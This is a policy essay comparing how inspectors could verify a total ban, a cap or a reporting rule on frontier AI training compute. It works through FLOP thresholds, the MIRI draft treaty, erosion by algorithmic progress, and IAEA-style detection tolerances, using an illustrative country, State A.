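# Verifying a total ban versus a cap on national frontier AI development

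## The two rules and what inspectors must confirm

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit who may train the most powerful models. No such agreement is in force. Some proposals follow a monopoly design, in which only one international laboratory may do frontier training, meaning the training of general-purpose AI models at or near the largest scale of the time. Others follow a coexistence design, in which national and corporate laboratories continue training alongside an international one but accept a limit or a duty to report.

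Either design needs inspectors, since a government that holds back its own AI industry will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. But the inspectors would be asking different things. Under a monopoly design they want to know whether any frontier training is going on outside the one permitted laboratory. Under a coexistence design they already know that it is going on, and have to establish how much of it there is and whether each laboratory declared it. (To declare something, here, is to report it to the verifier, the body that does the checking. That could be an international agency or another government.)

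### What there is to count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers against a body of data until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic on the same kinds of chip, so finding a building full of chips does not show what they are being used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call it a large leap to go from locating a data centre to determining its use.

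Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and R&D. Within R&D, most of the computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run must therefore distinguish it from many lawful uses.

A run's size is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Totals for large runs are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That entry is undated, and newer models may well have used more.

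Chips differ in speed, so totals are usually given in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads reach only a share of peak speed, called utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put at around half for well-run training.

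A laboratory needs data, algorithms, staff and electricity as well as computation. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Data and algorithms fit on a disk. Electricity and water have many other uses, so accounting for them would intrude on activities unrelated to AI. The case for counting computation is that high-end AI chips are both fairly specialised and bulky in the numbers that matter. This approach assumes that the amount of computation is a decent guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms weaken that assumption every year.

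### One laboratory and a moratorium

The fullest statement of the monopoly design is still *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a single, highly secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed definition.) A moratorium would apply everywhere else to training runs above a set amount of computation. Work on narrow models, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before. Hausenloy and colleagues justify the restrictions by arguing that evaluating a finished system comes too late if the system can gain dangerous abilities during training. They describe the aim as stewardship rather than absolute prohibition.

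The moratorium proposal covers verification only briefly. Member states would order cloud-computing providers to block any run above the limit, and would ensure "mutual verification" among themselves. According to the proposal, countries should need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' runs. In the longer term, member states would add chip export controls and a directory of chips.

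Reporting by compute providers may have looked adequate for a company that rents its computers, but it leaves a gap where the developer and the provider are the same firm. Epoch AI notes that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own very large numbers of chips. And if a government is behind the violation, other countries have little reason to trust a report from a provider it controls. Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not address the rules needed to enforce the ban.

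A more recent version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to chip-making, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI, and the members would ban all frontier training outside the project.

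The draft treaty text attached to the proposal is looser than this summary. It allows a member to train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Elsewhere in the same note, the members agree only to stop training frontier models "for AI R&D". An inspector would get quite different instructions from these three wordings. A run of 2×10^27 FLOP at a private company is a violation under the summary but may be legal under the treaty text, so the inspector would need to see a permit and then look into what the company trained the model to do.

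The draft also makes trade benefits for non-members conditional on "verifiably" staying below the threshold, but gives no method for verifying this. It would be unfair to criticize this omission too harshly, because Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and its author reports having since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable.

### Laboratories that carry on

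*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and then puts forward a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is a useful starting point for the coexistence design. The treaty would set a threshold of training computation, at a level chosen by the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Laboratories could train models above the threshold, but auditors would examine the models during development, as well as the laboratories' security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause its development. Ideally the treaty would cover public and private projects, both civilian and military.

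Scholefield and colleagues say that an international laboratory should have no exemption from the audits, but they do not propose creating one. For an inspector's purposes, their treaty therefore belongs with the coexistence designs, because large training runs are lawful in many places and the rules apply to everyone.

Auditors can only audit runs that have been declared or that inspectors have found, so the treaty also requires cloud providers to report how much computation their customers use. States must watch chip sales and transfers, monitor data centres remotely, and admit inspectors, sometimes at short notice. Hardware that tracks a chip's activity might be added later if the research succeeds.

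The treaty's rule is conditional, but a coexistence agreement could use a simpler one. It helps to distinguish three kinds of rule, because inspectors must look for different things under each.

One rule is a cap on the size of a training run. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes one in detail. A new international agency would agree limits on computation with its member states, the limits would become legally binding in each state, and chips would report their use to their owner and the agency. Models below the limit but above a lower threshold would have to meet international standards. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Under a cap, an inspector has to measure how much computation a run uses, because a run just under the limit is lawful and one just over it is a violation, though the two may be nearly impossible to tell apart from outside.

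Another rule caps the number of chips that a state or company may own. Baker and colleagues treat it as narrower than most rules because inspectors need only count chips, not check what they compute. This makes it much less intrusive. It is also less precise, because it limits the speed of training but not its size. A laboratory with half the chips can train the same model in twice the time.

The last is a reporting rule, which allows a run of any size as long as the laboratory declares it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set such a rule within the United States for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as Scholefield and colleagues recount. An inspector who finds a very large run has found a violation only if the laboratory did not declare it or understated its size.

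### A ban is a low limit with an exemption

A total ban, like a cap, needs a threshold. To make it enforceable, negotiators have to pick an amount of computation and forbid any training that uses more. Inspectors can't enforce a ban by looking for any training at all, because universities, hospitals and small companies train models every day and nobody proposes to stop them. There is also no physical event in a chip's work that marks the start of "frontier training".

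In proposals for a monopoly, a total ban is a low limit on computation for everybody except one facility. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a footnote. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil combine the same consortium with a global cap on computation, and they say the cap would spare the consortium a race against outsiders.

An inspector's work depends more on a design's compute threshold than on whether the design is called a ban or a cap. Forethought's threshold is a thousand times higher than the MAGIC paper's, and an inspector enforcing it would do mostly the same work as one enforcing a national cap of 10^27 FLOP. One agreement can also combine the two designs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for mandatory oversight than for prohibition, which would add a reporting rule below the ban.

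A ban does change the status of a large run once somebody finds it. No run above the limit is lawful outside the exempt facility, so no paperwork could excuse one found elsewhere. Under a cap or a reporting rule, some large runs are lawful, so a laboratory can disguise a violation as one of them by declaring the run and misstating only its size.

The exemption gives inspectors more to check. A single exempt facility in a neutral country, as in the MAGIC paper, is fairly easy to distinguish from other facilities. Forethought would spread the project's data centres over the founding members, with half of them in the United States. Inspectors would then have to distinguish exempt chips from ordinary ones within the same country and make sure that none moved between the two groups. Some designs also limit the exempt laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge for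 a joint laboratory that alone could go above 10^23 FLOP, with a limit of 2.5×10^25 FLOP for everyone, including the laboratory.

### Where the verification detail comes from

The monopoly proposals contain little detail on method, so most of what we can say about enforcing a monopoly comes from other agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected eight proposals that specify verification or enforcement in substantial detail, and left out those that deal only with institutions. Neither the MAGIC paper nor Forethought's note is among the eight. Even in this more practical literature, they found more attention to policing known facilities than to finding hidden ones.

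The proposals closest to a monopoly are those for a halt, under which nobody trains above the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a threshold, monitor chips for forbidden use and tampering, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. It builds on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which an internationally monitored development project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Miotti (2026) was still pressing for prohibition this September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

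The methods for verifying a halt should work fairly well for a monopoly, since the two rules are the same outside the exempt facility. The exception is that under a monopoly the international laboratory has a legitimate reason to assemble chips, staff and data for a huge run, which no one has under a halt. A cheating state could try to hide its purchases or its people among the laboratory's.

### Four things to confirm

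For a framework that fits bans and caps alike, the best available is the one by Baker and colleagues. They started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete, and split each half in two. A verifier would have to confirm that:

1. the state reported its declared uses accurately, so that a model really is the product of the run described;
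2. those declared uses comply with the rule;
3. the declared chips have no hidden uses;
4. the state has no hidden chips, whether in a secret data centre, in an undeclared part of a known one, or scattered over many small sites.

If all four hold, the state must be complying. In practice a verifier will be only fairly sure of each, and its overall confidence is about as high as its confidence in the least certain one, because a state that means to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to get past. For example, excellent meters in every declared data centre do little good if nobody is looking for undeclared data centres.

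Baker and colleagues note an exception to this reasoning. A state might combine some hidden use of declared chips with some hidden chips, each too small to notice, into one large violation. They propose leaving a margin by setting the alarm for each check at, say, half the size of the violation that the agreement is meant to exclude.

The framework covers only "large-scale" computation, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It is limited to this scale partly to spare smaller users from intrusion, and partly because verification often relies on sampling and approximation, so small violations may be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

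### State A

The rules are easier to compare using an invented country, State A. It has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents at 50 declared sites, 20,000 at each. Every chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, about half the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The international laboratory, if there is one, is outside State A, and its chips do not count towards the million. These numbers and the limits below are illustrative.

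State A is large but realistic. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million. The world's total had passed 15 million when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and it has grown since.

Inspectors visit State A under three rules, considered separately: a total ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, a requirement to report every run above 10^26 FLOP, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP on any run. The table shows how long State A would need to reach each threshold, generously assuming that its chips work together with no loss of efficiency.

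| Rule in State A (illustrative) | Limit | All 50 sites together | One site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 10^24 FLOP | 17 minutes | 14 hours |
| Reporting rule | 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 58 days |
| Cap | 10^27 FLOP | 12 days | 19 months |

The four checks look rather different in each row. To break the cap, State A might declare that a run used 8×10^26 FLOP when it used twice that, or report all of a run's compute but list it as two smaller runs, hoping nobody adds them up. Exceeding the cap in secret at a single site would take a year and a half. To break the ban, it would only need to train overnight at one site and log the work as ordinary inference for customers. It could also use a small hidden site, where 1,000 undeclared chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve days.

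The ban's limit also falls below the range that Baker and colleagues designed their framework to cover. If "thousands of chips for several months" is read modestly as 2,000 chips for two months, State A's chips would do about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ban's limit. The thresholds for the reporting rule and the cap are well above that figure. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need more sensitive methods than the framework offers, or the treaty would need a higher limit.

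## Setting the training threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, is the most detailed draft treaty in this field. It sets its training ban at 10^24 FLOP and includes three other limits, with reasons for each. MIRI calls the numbers best guesses that need further study.

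The draft calls for a halt, so it exempts no laboratory at the start, not even in the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. A monopoly agreement could use the same thresholds, but MIRI did not choose them with an exempt laboratory in mind.

### The four limits in the MIRI draft

MIRI would prefer a rule based on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training the model. A developer can estimate in advance how much computation training will take, so the MIRI draft uses that as a proxy for capability.

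The main limit in MIRI's draft is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. As of August 2025, models close to the state of the art had used only slightly more than this; DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for example, used about 3×10^24 FLOP. MIRI expected that models trained below the limit with the algorithms of the time would not be dangerous, and it wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. No experiment shows that 10^24 is safe and 10^25 is not. MIRI favors a low limit because it believes that one set too high could lead to human extinction, while one set too low would deprive the world of some useful models. People who think extinction is very unlikely will want a higher limit, and the draft contains no technical finding that would change their minds.

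The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what people already build. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Models are harder to scrap. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of many of them. Countries can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can try to stop people from improving them. The draft therefore bans post-training (any further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at reasoning) above 10^23 FLOP. The limit applies to each run, so a developer could put an old model through ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP without exceeding it. Inspectors would have to notice the pattern when the developer asked for approval.

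MIRI's proposal would require approval for every training run above 10^22 FLOP. The developer would have to report the run beforehand, with its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight. MIRI chose this figure because models of that size have appeared innocuous so far and because a hobbyist would not reach it by accident. The threshold would also let inspectors watch medium-sized runs to learn how capable models of a given size have become, and so whether the other limits are still low enough.

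The last limit is on chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Monitoring can't reach every chip, so any unmonitored group should be too small to train a large model in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A higher limit would shorten that time, and a lower one would affect more private owners and be harder to enforce. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the limit the book described as clearly safe, and MIRI accepts in the later draft that the limit may have to come down to eight.

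### From a threshold to a number of days

The two-year figure comes from a simple formula:

time to threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

The MIRI draft assumes that an H100 does 9.9×10^14 useful operations a second, half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 ÷ (10^4 × 9.9×10^14), or about 101,000 seconds, which is 1.2 days. With 100 chips it would take 117 days. Both results match the draft's own table.

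The times given earlier for State A come from the same formula. Its million chips together perform 10^21 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known data centre already has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than the whole of State A.

The treaty also has to define which operations count. Chips do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a developer could try to make a training run look smaller by converting between the two. To prevent this, the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher.

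An inspector may find it more useful to rearrange the formula to show how many chips a violator needs, by dividing the threshold by the operations one chip can do in a given time. In 90 days, one of State A's chips does about 7.8×10^21 operations. About 130 chips could therefore reach a ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in that time, and they would fit in a few server racks. Reaching the cap of 10^27 FLOP would take about 130,000 chips, which would need a large data centre.

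### Thresholds in law and the runs of 2026

The thresholds now in law are higher than MIRI's and carry milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Neither state law limits the size of a run or requires developers to announce each run in advance. Their threshold is similar to the one in State A's reporting rule, but an inspector relying only on these laws would often learn about a run after it was over.

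| Threshold | Where it applies | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval, MIRI draft | 1 or 2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training, MIRI draft | 13 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training, MIRI draft; State A's ban (illustrative) | 130 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 and RAISE Act; State A's reporting rule (illustrative) | 13,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | State A's cap (illustrative) | 130,000 |

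Most developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, so the 2026 figures available for comparison are second-hand. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts another run at 1.3×10^27 FLOP and tentatively identifies it as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If these figures are about right, State A's cap is roughly at today's frontier, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP is a thousand times below it.

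But some of the leading models are much smaller. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply in the same thread quotes Anthropic as saying that some of these models pushed the frontier of capabilities, and adds that its largest models may well have used more. On Anthropic's account, most of its 2026 models would fall outside the California definition, and with a threshold of 10^26, State A could train models like them without reporting anything.

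Larger models are also not always much more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Two laboratories using the same amount of computation may produce quite different models, depending on their methods. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds a threshold. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it had to estimate the training computation of some from their test scores because the developers had released too little information.

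### What wears a threshold down

A fixed limit on training FLOP allows more capable models over time. Researchers find better training methods and data, so reaching the same level of ability takes less computation each year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

The MIRI draft assumes that the computation needed falls threefold each year. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about the same rate by tracking the cost of running open models that achieve a given test score and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is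 between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower rate of 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they measure different things. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data. MIRI's "catch-up" rate describes how little compute a follower needs to match an existing result, with all the help that comes from going second. The catch-up rate is probably more relevant to a treaty, since a cheat would use whatever data and methods were available, but it is also less reliable. According to the Epoch AI essay, many of these estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models, which can give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold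 improvement in a year.

There is some reason to think that a strict limit would slow its own erosion. Ho's study implied that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute the gap to inventions that help more in larger runs, which a strict limit would prevent. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two such inventions make up 88% of the gains for large models.

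If algorithmic gains depend on scale, much of what looked like steady progress in ideas came from building bigger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been much smaller without growing computation. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would then stay effective for longer than the historical rate of progress suggests. If I were a negotiator, I would not rely on this too heavily, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a million times below even the ban's threshold, and models kept improving in 2025 although the computation used to train them grew little.

 

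Post-training weakens a threshold in a different way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that, on some science and mathematics tests, an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times the training computation to match the first models taught to reason like this. A limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training may therefore still allow a large improvement to an old model. Reinforcement learning is also hard to count, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which looks like inference. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training.

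A developer can also improve a model's results without more training by letting it work longer on each problem. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a hypothesis that halving a model's training compute can be offset by doubling its inference compute. A limit on training would not cover the extra inference. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This helps only if they monitor inference as well as training, and the MIRI draft would mostly leave inference on existing models alone.

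Distillation is the most direct way to get under a threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the usual count excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computation. If that ratio held for today's models, which is far from certain, a developer with a teacher trained at State A's cap of 10^27 FLOP could train a student with 3×10^25 FLOP, well below the reporting threshold.

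A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs does not normally surpass the teacher, so the damage depends on which teachers exist. Under a halt, only the old models are available. Under a cap, every national laboratory may lawfully build a new teacher up to the limit. Under a monopoly, the teachers include the international laboratory's models, and if the public can use them, anyone can collect their outputs. To protect the ban, the exempt laboratory would have to restrict access to its best models.

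### The same thresholds after three years

At the draft's rate of threefold a year, the computation needed falls by a factor of 27 in three years. To keep out the same models, the ban's limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 3.7×10^22 FLOP and the cap's from 10^27 to 3.7×10^25 FLOP. The table shows the limits required at other rates and how quickly a small group of State A's chips could reach each one. Under the original limits, 16 chips need two years to reach the ban's limit and 1,000 chips need 32 years to reach the cap's.

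| Yearly fall in computation needed | Ban after three years | Time on 16 chips | Cap after three years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4×10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 2.4×10^26 FLOP | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10^22 FLOP | 27 days | 3.7×10^25 FLOP | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 10^21 FLOP | 17 hours | 10^24 FLOP | 12 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6×10^18 FLOP | 5 minutes | 4.6×10^21 FLOP | 77 minutes |

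Both limits fall by the same factor, but the ban becomes unenforceable first. At the threefold rate, a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could break the lowered ban in under a month. Restoring the original two years would require cutting the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so two to six good home computers would be enough to require monitoring. MIRI gives this problem as the main reason for restricting research into better algorithms, and says that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

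Inspectors could still verify the lowered cap. One of State A's sites could reach 3.7×10^25 FLOP in three weeks, compared with 19 months for the old cap, but it would still need 20,000 chips. Lowering the cap would be politically difficult, because laboratories would have to accept a limit below the size of models they had already trained when they wanted to train much larger ones. Training computation at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. After three more years at that rate, a 10^27 FLOP run would grow to about 10^29, more than 3,000 times the lowered cap. A government whose companies had built data centres for runs of that size would have a strong reason to block the change.

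If nobody lowers either limit, then after three years at the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today, which is still less than the largest runs of 2026. A run at the cap would achieve what takes 2.7×10^28 FLOP today, more than anyone is known to have used. Leaving the ban's limit unchanged is therefore safer than leaving the cap's unchanged, at least for a while. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, that period is short, because after three years the ban would allow models as capable as those the cap allows now.

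Any agreement therefore needs a quick way to change its thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. MIRI's *Summary* also mentions a general review every three years, which is too slow. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like it could arrive between reviews with little warning.

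### Is there a number that works?

A threshold has to let useful work through and keep dangerous models out, and it is possible that no number does both.

At 10^24 FLOP, the ban would already have prohibited training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and which took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train. People could go on using it, since the MIRI draft allows inference on existing models, but nobody could train a successor. The draft would let the technical body permit runs above the limit for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations. That seems sensible, but inspectors would then have to judge what a model is for as well as how large it is. Each reduction in the threshold would also affect more universities and small companies. How many is hard to estimate, because even published models are difficult to count at this level. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds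 far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of models could easily be four times its projection.

Negotiators might choose 10^27 to avoid all this, as Forethought did. Nearly every training run so far would then be lawful, and only the exempt international laboratory could exceed the threshold. But if such runs are dangerous because nobody can predict or control the result, it is not obvious why that laboratory should be allowed to do them. MIRI argues that it should not do so yet, because it believes nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make advanced AI reliably act on human values.

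Theft makes the problem worse, because a ban on training elsewhere would do very little to contain a dangerous model stolen from the exempt laboratory. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. There is also no known way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

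Supporters of a monopoly reasonably reply that a single laboratory has no lawful rival to race against, so it can go slowly, and that one site is easier to guard than a dozen. MIRI acknowledges that, under a halt, governments that suspected a covert project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build the technology themselves. An international laboratory would give them another option.

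This reply supports a joint laboratory with its own training limit, as in Tolga Bilge's proposal, better than one that may train at any scale. Under the MIRI draft, an internationally monitored project would be considered only after researchers had spent years showing that they could solve problems of control. A monopoly agreement could also start with a halt that covers the international laboratory. Until the laboratory's exemption began, inspectors who found a training run above the threshold would not have to determine whose it was to know that it broke the agreement.

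## Deciding how much undetected training is tolerable

No inspectorate could promise to find every forbidden training run, so governments have to decide beforehand how large an undetected run they can tolerate. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem in the 1980s. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, told the US Senate that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. James Baker, Secretary of State during the later talks on long-range weapons, added that a verifier should detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk. Ford (2010), in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?*, calls these two requirements the Nitze-Baker standard and thinks nobody has offered anything closer to an official test.

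The standard allows for some cheating to go undetected. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a similar standard in past American practice, under which a treaty was verifiable enough if the United States expected to notice a significant violation early enough to "respond and offset any threat" from it. The foreword to a book on verification by Krass, written at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. The warning applies to AI too, since someone who dislikes an agreement can always ask for more certainty.

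### What counts as significant

If a run goes undetected under a reporting rule, other governments lose the warning that the rule was meant to give them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines such an agreement between the United States and China and considers it weaker than a cap but still useful. A hidden run is significant if the other side would have acted differently had it known. If State A openly trains several models at 5×10^26 FLOP, an undeclared run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP probably wouldn't change anyone's plans, but one five times larger than any declared run would.

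If a training run over the cap goes undetected, the violator gains a lead over laboratories that stopped at the limit. The size of the lead depends on how far the run exceeded the cap.

A significant violation is harder to define under a ban. Negotiators could count any training run above the legal limit, or only a run large enough to produce something dangerous or to rival the international laboratory. These thresholds may be far apart, since MIRI's limit includes a safety margin. The stricter reading is easier to calculate with and is probably what most people expect of a ban.

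The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has had to put numbers on the same kind of judgement. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium that isn't highly enriched.

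The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Even nuclear inspectors do not aim for near-certainty in every check. They choose a target probability of detecting a loss, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%.

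An AI agreement would need its own version of each number. The training threshold can stand in for the significant quantity. The detection time should be short enough for other governments to act before the violator has finished the model and copied it. For State A, 90 days is a reasonable illustration because it is within the range the IAEA uses for used fuel, and large training runs commonly take a few months.

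### The share that can go unexplained

In 90 days, State A's million chips can do 10^6 × 10^15 × 7.8×10^6, or 7.8×10^27 operations. Suppose that inspectors can't explain what some fraction of these were for. In the worst case, all of them went into a single hidden run. To exclude a run at the threshold, the unaccounted fraction must stay below a maximum:

largest tolerable fraction = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × detection time)

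For the ban, this is 10^24 ÷ 7.8×10^27, or about 0.013%. The table gives the results for all three rules and for other detection times.

| Detection time | Ban (10^24 FLOP) | Reporting rule (10^26 FLOP) | Cap (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.17% | 17% | Over 100% |
| 30 days | 0.04% | 3.9% | 39% |
| 90 days | 0.013% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 1 year | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

The entry over 100% means that State A could not reach the cap in a week even with every chip it has. In the other cases, slower detection requires more exact accounting because a hidden run has more time to accumulate compute. The tolerance also shrinks as a country buys more chips. If State A doubled its stock to two million, each percentage would halve, even with the same treaty and inspection methods.

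Undeclared chips count against the same allowance. If detection takes 90 days, about 130 of them would use up the ban's entire allowance, even if inspectors could explain every operation at the 50 declared sites.

The tolerance under the cap is a thousand times the tolerance under the ban because the cap's limit is a thousand times higher. What negotiators call the rule doesn't affect the result. Forethought's monopoly design, which has a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, would therefore allow inspectors in State A the same 13% tolerance as the cap. A coexistence agreement that capped national runs at 10^24 FLOP would allow them 0.013%.

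A violator can evade a limit on any fixed period by spreading the diversion over several periods. Suppose inspectors check State A's accounts every 90 days and, under the cap, raise the alarm when 13% of its compute is unaccounted for. State A could divert 6% each quarter, save the partly trained model between sessions, and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over six months without setting off the alarm. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "protracted diversion", and it keeps a running total of missing material over several accounting periods as well as checking each one. AI inspectors would need to do the same, with the one-year percentages as a second alarm. This would help meet the second half of the Nitze-Baker standard, which calls for detecting patterns of marginal violations.

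### Stretching a lawful run

The 13% figure assumes that State A builds its forbidden model entirely in secret. Under a cap it has no need to. It could declare a lawful run of 10^27 FLOP and secretly add to it. The extra computation for a given overshoot is then much smaller:

- To exceed the cap by 10%, State A has to hide 10^26 FLOP, which is 1.3% of its 90-day total.
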